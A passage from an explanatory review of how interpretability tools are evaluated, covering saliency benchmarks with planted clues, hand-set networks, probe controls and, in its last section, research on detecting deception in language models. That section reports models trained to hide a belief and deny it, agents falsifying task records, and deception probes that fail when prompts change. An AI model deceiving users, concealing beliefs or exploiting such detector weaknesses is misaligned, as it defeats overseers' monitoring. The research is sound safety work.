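Neither result proves the axioms false. Completeness concerns how to divide an output's difference from a baseline among the input features, and problems arise when people use the resulting attributions to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the intended use first, then running the network many times to get the answer directly. They found the correct answers for their own experiments this way, using 20 copies of each input that differed in one feature. Enough runs can therefore establish what a network would output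 if its input changed, but they do not reveal how the network arrives at its output.

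## Images with a planted clue and networks with hand-set weights

Suppose a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre sees far more cancer and prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, so the network may learn to rely on the timestamp instead of the tissue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) gives this example because people use saliency maps to find such clues. Nobody knows which clues ordinary images contain, so researchers plant one themselves to test whether the maps find it.

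### Making the clue necessary

Making sure that a network uses a planted clue is harder than planting it. In 2020, Adebayo and three other researchers trained a network to tell dogs from birds on pictures in which the background always matched the animal. They assumed that a correct saliency map would highlight the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same pictures, it reached high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone, and from both together, so a map that highlighted the animal could also have been correct.

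Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used a weaker kind of ground truth. Their data set, BAM, contains objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, pasted into scenes of ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the first network's accuracy fell to 9.7 per cent, about chance, while the second's did not fall. A dog therefore matters more to the first network, whatever its absolute importance, so a good tool should give its pixels higher scores there. GradCAM showed a clear difference between the two networks, and Guided Backpropagation showed little. Yang and Kim also made dog-like patches that left a network's output almost unchanged. Apart from GradCAM and plain gradients, most tools gave the patch much higher scores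 than the scenery it covered in over 80 per cent of the images.

Zhou and colleagues wanted an absolute answer, so they made the rest of the picture useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern.
2. Give every photograph a new label, which agrees with the species with probability r. At r = 0.5, this amounts to tossing a coin.
3. Add a clue, such as a watermark, to every photograph whose new label is "positive", and leave the others alone.
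4. Train a network on the new labels and measure its accuracy on photographs it has not seen.

After the second step, no network using only the bird can have an expected accuracy above max(r, 1 − r), which is 50 per cent at r = 0.5. Suppose a network at that setting labels 194 of 200 test photographs correctly (97 per cent). A network that ignored the watermark would have a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ of doing that well. Memorising the coin tosses for the training photographs would not help with new ones, so the network must be using the watermark.

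The network may also use the watermark's absence. If positive photographs have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones along the bottom, a network can recognise a negative photograph by its empty top edge, and a faithful map would then highlight that empty edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every possible clue region as correct for both labels. They note that earlier tests, including BAM, often counted only the clue that was present and so risked rejecting correct maps.

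### How the tools did

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and five kinds of clue: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For each of these, the researchers calculated the share of a map's total score that fell inside the correct region. A perfect tool should score close to 100 per cent, and a random map would score the percentage of the image that the region covers.

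SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent for regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. No tool was consistently near 100 per cent, and the results varied with the kind of clue. The tools often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, so a map may give the wrong reason for a negative prediction. No tool was reliably good at finding faint clues, the ones a person is most likely to need help with.

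Other values of r allow a finer test. At r = 0.8, a network could reach 80 per cent accuracy from the bird alone. If a network using both is almost always right, adding the clue first raises accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, and adding it second raises it from at most 80 to 100. The clue's average gain is at least 35 of the 50 points, so it should get at least 70 per cent of the credit. SHAP approximates an average of this kind, but its maps followed this pattern only for watermarks and not for the other clues.

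A clue can also be planted in text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. The networks reached over 97 per cent accuracy. These networks contain attention weights, which set how much each word counts in the network's summary of the review. People often read these weights as explanations. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words but received only 8.6 per cent of the attention.

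### What high accuracy leaves open

High accuracy proves that a network uses the clue, but not that it uses nothing else. Let c be +1 if the watermark is present and −1 if it is absent, and let b be +1 for one species and −1 for the other. Suppose the network calculates

s = 10c + 4b

and answers "positive" when s is above zero. It is right every time, because 4b is never large enough to change the sign. Yet the bird does affect the score, and a faithful map could reasonably give it 4/14 of the credit, or 29 per cent. By the standard of Zhou and colleagues, that map would be wrong.

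They argue that other features can have little influence on a network with over 95 per cent accuracy, since that influence can only account for the few remaining errors. But the bird in this example influences the network without causing errors, so accuracy alone cannot rule out such influence. Training is unlikely to produce it unless the network memorises training photographs, so it is unlikely to explain every low score.

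Accuracy also doesn't show which part of the clue a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with planted objects in the centre and at the edge, all relevant to the label by design. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. A tool that correctly ignored the centre would have scored lower for missing half of the planted answer. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because their score only requires a map to stay inside the region, not to fill it.

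Researchers have met the same problem with graph networks, which process points joined by lines. A common test plants a "house", a square with a triangle on top, and trains a network to recognise the points that belong to it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. If the network uses only the triangle, a tool that returns the triangle is correct even though it doesn't match the planted answer. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber and colleagues criticised the standard way of testing such tools on these grounds, arguing that no faithful tool can recover the planted evidence when the network has learned something else. They proposed three replacement tasks, called infection, community and saturation.

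### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues removed the doubt about what the network had learned by not training it. Their main network names the most common of several colours in an image, and they chose every weight themselves. The basic part is a detector for a single whole number. For the number 5, first define

step₄(x) = max(0, x − 4) − max(0, x − 5)

which is 0 for whole numbers up to 4 and 1 for all larger ones. Define step₅ in the same way, one place higher. Then step₄(x) − step₅(x) is 1 when x is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. A colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so three such detectors can recognise it. The network adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many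 as a small trained image classifier.

Every pixel in a coloured patch now counts equally for its own colour and against the others, and the plain background does not count. Zhang and colleagues compared each tool's map with this answer, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both stray highlights and missed pixels, and set the pass mark at 0.5.

Integrated Gradients failed with its usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the dark grey of the background. Covering patches of the image also failed with black and passed with dark grey. LIME, which covers regions of an image and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's responses, passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that counted for a colour with those that counted against it. These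 results can help people choose settings, but the baseline result is hard to apply to photographs, where no colour clearly represents missing content.

Researchers can also check the deletion tests on a network with a known answer, which supplies the correct maps that Tomsett and colleagues lacked. Zhang and colleagues ranked the tools by the known answer and by a deletion test, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.61. They then added parts to the network that respond erratically to colours it was not designed for, as a trained network may do with unfamiliar images. The correlation fell to 0.47. For a test that inserts pixels instead of deleting them, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02, so that test was no longer useful for ranking the tools.

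Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. One difference is the number detector, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 4 to 5, then falls back to 0 at 6. Trained networks seldom depend on one exact shade, so a tool that uses gradients may fail on a spike that would rarely occur in them. Such a failure refutes the claim that the tool works on every network of this general type, but it does not show that the tool would fail on a trained network.

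Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, provide some evidence on that, because they tested tools on hand-set networks and on trained networks meant to do the same job. Each of their small networks isolates one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time. In one, a second feature can cancel the first. Their medical illustration is a normal temperature, which is reassuring unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. A one-line version is

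f(x, d) = max(0, x − 10d)

where x lies between 0 and 1, and d is 1 if the patient took the drug. At x = 0.5 and d = 1, the output is 0 and so are both slopes, so plain gradients give neither feature any credit. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does no better, because the slopes are zero all along its path. But averaging over the two orders of switching the features on gives x a score of +0.25 and d a score of −0.25, which reveals the cancellation.

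The table shows the tools' average squared error on networks with cancelling features. Shapley value sampling estimates the average over orders directly, and KernelSHAP estimates it by fitting a weighted sum. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network from differences between the input and a reference input.

| Tool | Hand-set network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
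| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME (linear version) | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Shapley value sampling does far better than Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on the hand-set network, but the three perform about equally on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer slopes vanish at once. A researcher who had seen only the hand-set results would have rejected two tools that did well on the trained network. The trained-network results are less certain, because those networks had not learned the task perfectly and the errors are measured against the intended behaviour. A tool could therefore score worse for correctly reporting a network's mistake.

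Known answers can also catch programming errors, a more modest use that doesn't depend on realism. In another of the hand-set networks, some features add the same amount to every class score and so don't affect the final probabilities. DeepLIFT should give them no credit, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong case. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

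### Measuring the answer on a trained network

Another option is to keep the trained network and obtain the answer by experiment. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The importance of a part is defined as

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

where f is the network's output. The training data include birds with missing parts, so removing one does not produce an unfamiliar input. Since the answer comes from the network itself, it remains available when the network has learned badly. That matters here, because one of the three networks, which classifies birds from their outlines rewritten as a series of distances, scored only 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect classification.

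None of the nine tools did well on all three kinds of data. On bird silhouettes, the best similarity to the measured answer was 0.38 out of 1. LIME highlighted the bird but not the right parts of it, so it came last on similarity, at 0.29, but first on a measure of how well tools separate relevant from irrelevant areas.

On the third kind of data, tables with three numerical features, plain gradients scored 0.98 and the next best tool 0.78. This looks like a triumph for gradients, but it follows almost directly from the definition. Each feature takes values in steps of 0.01, and its true importance is the change in output when it goes down by one step:

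f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂xⱼ

The right-hand side is the gradient times a constant. A definition based on larger changes might have favoured a different tool.

The definition of importance used for the birds can also miss parts that the network uses. If a network can recognise a species from either the beak or the tail, removing one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that delete one feature at a time. As with the one-line network earlier, the correct scores depend on how importance is defined, even when the weights are set by hand. XAI-Units, for example, computes them by setting features to a baseline, usually zero.

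### Scoring against the data instead of the network

The studies discussed so far sought ground truth about the model, even where the planted clue was a poor guide to it. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) deliberately uses ground truth about the data instead. Its images contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background. A pixel counts as important if it belongs to the blocks that determine the label, whether or not the network uses it.

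This rule conflicts with faithfulness when a network uses a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the label by itself but helps to cancel noise in another input. Clark and colleagues give the example of background pixels that show how brightly a scene is lit, which a network can use to correct the brightness of the object. In the simplest case, the label y is +1 or −1, n is random noise, and the network sees

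x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n

The network computes x₁ − x₂, which equals y, so it is always right. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, x₁ alone gives at most 63 per cent accuracy, and x₂ alone gives 50 per cent because it is pure noise. A faithful map must credit x₂, because the network depends on it as heavily as on x₁, but under the rule of Clark and colleagues that credit is an error.

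Clark and colleagues tested 16 tools on three kinds of network. Correlating neighbouring background pixels creates suppressors, and the tools mostly scored lower with this background than with independent noise. In some of these settings, a simple edge filter scored higher than nearly every tool. Clark and colleagues conclude that the tools struggle to tell suppressors from the important pixels. But scores would also drop if the networks had learned to use the background and the tools had correctly highlighted it. They also acknowledge that a network may use only some of the block's pixels, and they chose scores that penalise a tool less for missing pixels in the block than for highlighting pixels outside it.

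Their rule suits some purposes. A doctor may take a highlighted area on a scan for a sign of disease, and a suppressor is not one. But an engineer needs to know that the network depends on x₂. If the sensor that supplies x₂ breaks and always reads zero, the network's accuracy drops from 100 to 63 per cent, and a map that left x₂ dark would not have shown this risk.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction between two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in missing features. Suppose a network's output is x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. One version fills in a missing feature without regard to the others, and it gives x₂ a score of zero because the network doesn't use it. The other version uses the known features to predict the missing ones, and it gives x₁ and x₂ equal credit because either one predicts the other. The paper recommends choosing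 between the versions according to the application. Researchers still disagree about the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues favour the first version for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues object that it feeds the model combinations of values that never occur in real data.

The choice of benchmark determines what a high score can show about a tool. In the simplest XAI-TRIS task, the blocks always appear in the same two places, so a program could find the important pixels and score very well without examining the network, by correlating each pixel with the label across the data set.

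## Probes for grammar and probes for deception

A probe has an advantage over a saliency map because the researcher usually has the correct labels. Linguists have tagged large collections of English text by hand, and nobody doubts that "dog" is a noun in "the dog barked". It is less clear what a probe's accuracy on these tags reveals about the language model. The model may encode the grammar in its activations, or the probe may have learned the grammar from its training labels.

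### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then created a control task, which keeps the words and the tags but removes the grammar:

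1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might always be an adverb.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them correctly only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe that does this well could also score well on the real task by memorising, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

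The table shows their results as percentages. The linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each tag, while the others are small neural networks with a hidden layer between the activations and the tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

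The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real grammar and 21.6 points higher on nonsense, so its tiny advantage on real grammar may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy and raises selectivity considerably. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not help here.

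Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. With the large probe, accuracy on the real tags was 97.0 per cent for ELMo's second layer and 97.1 per cent for a version of ELMo whose context-processing layers had never been trained. These accuracies suggest that training taught those layers nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and only 1.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang argue that the untrained layers leave each word easy to identify, so the probe can memorise. Words are harder to identify in the trained layer, so the probe must rely on something ELMo learned.

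### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises probes for being good. They define the aim of probing as estimating how much information the activations R carry about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before looking at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction error, measured in bits as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(T | R) except by luck in the sample. Subtracting that error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the tag, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large it is. They then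 don't have to decide whether the activations encode the grammar or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the activations.

They also see nothing wrong with memorising, since knowing a language includes remembering its words. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data, and they doubt that a probe is better for being bad at memorising these tags.

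In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the tags have 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The best probe on BERT, a language model from Google, left 0.23 bits, so the activations carry about 3.4 bits of information about the tags. However, a probe on fastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, left only 0.39 bits. BERT's use of context therefore reduced the uncertainty by only a further 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. This could not happen with perfect probes, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training probes on limited data.

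They point out that, under their definition, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. This is because BERT almost certainly gives different activations to any two different sentences, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from them. An encrypted copy of the sentence would contain the same amount of information. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about BERT.

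People who use simple probes can reply that they want to know how easily the information can be extracted. Each later layer of a network can do only limited computation, so it could readily use a property that a weighted sum picks out, but not one hidden in a cipher. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as another reading of Hewitt and Liang's work and recommend that future research pursue it. They add that nobody has a good definition of ease. The number of layers in a probe doesn't measure it, because a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. The dispute is therefore largely about what "encode" should mean, much as the dispute over the one-line network was about what "contribution" should mean.

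Selectivity is at best a rough measure of how easy a property is to extract, because it depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe's capacity. For all three probing methods, that accuracy was substantially lower on a language model with random weights than on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang's figures also vary with the activations. Their linear probe got 75.7 per cent of the random tags right on the untrained layers, 71.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent on its second. A low control score may therefore mean that the probe is weak or that the words are hard to identify from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode"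 means "make easy to extract", but it doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

### Readable but unused

Suppose a network judges whether film reviews are favourable, and one of its layers has two activations. The first, h₁, is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The second, h₂, is +1 for a review in the past tense and −1 for one in the present. The network's answer is h₁. A linear probe on this layer will identify the tense perfectly, although the tense has no effect on the answer.

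We can test whether the network uses h₁ or h₂ by setting each to zero for every review. Zeroing h₂ reduces a tense probe to chance but leaves the network's answers unchanged, while zeroing h₁ makes the answers disappear. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed a method of this kind called amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In the same year, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy questioned whether accurate probing implies that a property matters for the model's task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites their work for the conclusion that probes detect what a network encodes rather than what it uses.

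Erasing the direction that carries tense could change a real network's answers even if the network doesn't use tense, because that direction may also carry part of something else, such as the length of the review. A good experiment therefore compares the effect with that of erasing an unrelated direction.

### A probe that succeeds on an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper gives an equivalent for language models, using a BERT with random weights that had never been trained on any text and so had learned nothing about sentiment. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations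 over the words of each sentence. A simple probe could then predict, better than chance, whether a sentence was positive or negative.

The probe can succeed because a random network still gives each word its own numbers. Suppose "wonderful" becomes (0.9, −0.2) and "dreadful" becomes (−0.3, 0.7). A probe with weights (1, −1) scores the first at 1.1 and the second at −1.0, and it can learn those weights from the labelled sentences. The random layers above mix the words' numbers together but preserve information about which words were present. The probe then learns sentiment entirely from the labels, using the network only for information about which words were in the sentence.

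The paper's remedy is to use random networks as null models, which show what a method reports when there is nothing to find. The researchers reset BERT's weights at random 100 times, trained a new probe on each version and computed

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one) / (100 + 1)

If 7 of the 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If none do, p is about 0.01. This test resembles randomising the weights to test saliency maps, except that each random network gets a newly trained probe.

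The paper reports three tests of this kind, with different outcomes.

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of the trained BERT remained significantly better than the null model.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors that the model starts from and randomised only the layers above. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and after all the random layers this fell to about 38 per cent. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, so here the result survived.

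A probe can beat guessing because the words already reveal the answer or because the network learned to compute it from them, and comparing the probe with the null model separates the two. The sentiment result shows that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT's activations, though they may still contain it. The choice of null model also matters, since one that keeps the trained word vectors tests only whether the later layers add anything to them.

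### Why deception is harder to label

AI companies and governments would like a probe that reveals when a model is deceiving people. Training and testing one requires activations labeled "deceptive" or "honest". But a false statement may be a lie, a mistake or a line of fiction, depending on what the model believes and intends, so labeling the activations requires knowing the same internal facts the probe is meant to reveal. This circularity is much worse than it was for grammar, where linguists could supply the labels without looking inside a network.

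Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create false beliefs in someone else to bring about some outcome. They treat a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it does. We can usually guess what an animal wants, so we can work out what it believes from what it does. A dog that wants food and runs to the kitchen presumably believes there is food there. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its goals and its beliefs, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had raised related difficulties about lie detectors for language models.

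Smith and colleagues describe several ways a label can be wrong. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, the model may be more like the opossum. To find out, they would need to vary the situation, for example by making Alice openly sceptical, and see whether the model's behaviour adapts.

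Role-play is another source of doubt. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but it also described its steely posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation. When they asked it to guess who would write such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher.

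A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A researcher who had recorded that Gemini normally calls itself Gemini would label its claim to be Qwen a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the claim is better described as a sincere statement of a new belief. After the MASK role-plays, by contrast, Gemini almost always returned to its usual identity when told to stop.

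### How recent evaluations obtained their labels

The easiest method is to instruct a model to lie and label its answers by the instruction. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built one of the test sets in *Did you lie?* this way. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then repeated each one with a prompt that encouraged honesty and another that encouraged lying. The neutral answer is evidence of what the model believes. They acknowledge that some prompts, especially the role-plays, may lead the model to actually believe the false answer, so they use this set mainly to compare detectors.

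von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the question of sincerity by defining it away. For them, a lie is any statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They had three models answer questions both as assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. By their definition a flat-earther's sincere-sounding denial is a lie, because the user receives the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. This makes the labels much easier to check, but they no longer record deceptive intent.

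They used the labels to test eight earlier probes, measuring performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true answer a higher truthfulness score than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. However, the false answers always followed a prompt that set up a character, and the true answers never did, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and one based on Cooney and colleagues' method fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below guessing.

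One cause seems to be that the probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In a further test, the researchers asked a model "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared the answers "(13)", which is true but ignores the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the false answers that followed the instruction as more truthful. Like Hewitt and Liang's control task, this test breaks the usual link between the property of interest and an easier one that a probe might have learned instead.

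von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included true answers given against instructions. It scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same character prompt. They expect that other confusions remain, and their own results support this. On the model Gemma 4, the probe based on Cooney and colleagues' method nearly aced the test for obedience and two similar ones, yet it scored only 0.17 with the shared character prompt.

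Other evaluations use a second language model as a judge. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) labelled instructed lies by their prompts, but used a judge for answers where the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. Each prompt contained the relevant facts, so the judge could check whether the answer contradicted or omitted them. On 120 answers that a person also rated, the judge and the person agreed 85 per cent of the time about fabrication and 82 per cent about omission.

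The judge's instructions can change the result considerably. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the instructions on 200 responses from a model trained under pressure to deceive. The judge labelled 57.5 per cent of the responses deceptive under one version and 74 per cent under the other. A person who rated the 33 disputed responses without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter version on 28 of them, often because the response had used a euphemism to obscure an awkward fact.

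*AgentDecept* (2026) also relied on judged labels, this time for AI agents that falsify things while carrying out tasks. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, but when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9 per cent of the falsified runs. Allowing false alarms on 2 per cent raised this to 56.8 per cent. The probe cannot have read Gemini's intentions, because it used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed a replay of Gemini's actions. It must have detected something in the record of the run that another model could also represent, which is still useful for auditing.

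Cooney and colleagues tried to get closer to belief by using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained these models to keep secrets. For example, they trained one to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only the answers in which the written reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model chose the feminine form of the verb. In the best version of the training, models acted on the secret in 78 per cent of such tasks.

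This is stronger evidence of belief than an instruction to lie, but Cooney and colleagues recognise that it is circular. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can detect in some other way. Cooney and colleagues' selection also favoured one of the detectors they were comparing, a judge that reads the written reasoning. Smith and colleagues add that anyone who takes labels from written reasoning will mark every deception not spelled out there as honest, and future models may deceive this way more often.

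### Whether instructed lying can stand in for the real thing

Testing a detector on instructed lies is validation by construction, because the researcher arranges the lies. Using the result to validate the detector for other deception requires the transfer premise, which three of the evaluations tested directly. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, except for Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their figure is the probability that a deceptive answer gets a higher lie score than a truthful answer to the same question. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

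| Evaluation and detector | Instructed lying | Other deception |
|---|---|---|
| Luikham, probe trained on instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, four probes | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| Cooney and colleagues, probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Cooney and colleagues, probe on a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Luikham's result is the most encouraging. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.93 on other spontaneous cases, only 0.04 higher than one trained on instructed lies. That figure comes from the best choice of where in the text to train and apply the probe. It also doesn't measure how well probes tell kinds of deception apart. Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in instructed answers recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions.

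The same experiments provide further evidence that what a probe can read from activations can differ from what the model uses, and that intervening can work well even where a probe finds almost nothing. At the last word-piece of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, a probe trained on spontaneous deception did barely better than guessing. Yet the directions that Luikham derived from activations at that position changed the model's behaviour the most. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication raised the judge's average score for fabrication on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100.

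Hollinsworth and colleagues found a much larger gap, which their detector's overall AUROC of 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B had obscured. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test had arisen without an instruction, and the detector flagged 2 per cent of these at its usual threshold.

They don't conclude that the detector is broken, because the label may be wrong. In one example, a religious leader asks an AI system how safely it has handled donated shipments, after an audit found that explosives got through its checkpoint. The answers labeled "truthful" and "deceptive" both praise the system's record, then disclose the explosives in nearly the same words. The detector gave both a lie score of 0.09. Someone who trusts the labels will conclude that the detector missed a lie, while someone who trusts the detector will conclude that there was no lie to find. A reader can compare these two answers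 and see why the detector gave them the same score. Reading them would help less if they differed only in what the model intended.

The drop in Cooney and colleagues' figures has more than one cause. To test whether training was responsible, they gave ordinary models the gender secret in a prompt instead. The probe on the answer was still close to guessing, so it had trouble with this style of lying whether or not training had produced it. The probe on the follow-up question, which asks the model whether it lied, scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably does explain its decline. The threshold is also part of the problem. The AUROC of the probe on the answer fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and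 colleagues that introduced this probe, they also found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies detected at 1 per cent false alarms from at least 96 per cent to 73 per cent.

Instructed lying may not be a single phenomenon. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind in hindsight raised it by 0.108. A detector's success on one set of instructed lies is therefore weak evidence about other instructed lies, and weaker evidence about uninstructed deception.

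None of these evaluations contains an agreed case of strategic deception by a model acting on its own goals. Smith and colleagues allow that detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to such cases, but they object that nobody can test this yet, so a positive reading could not justify a step as serious as withdrawing a model from use. Cooney and colleagues similarly doubt that probes can support confident claims about what a model believes, but they see more promise in using them as one auditing tool among several. A probe used for auditing only needs to respond to something that goes along with misbehaviour, and researchers can check for misbehaviour without first settling what the model believes.

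## A published circuit used as the right answer

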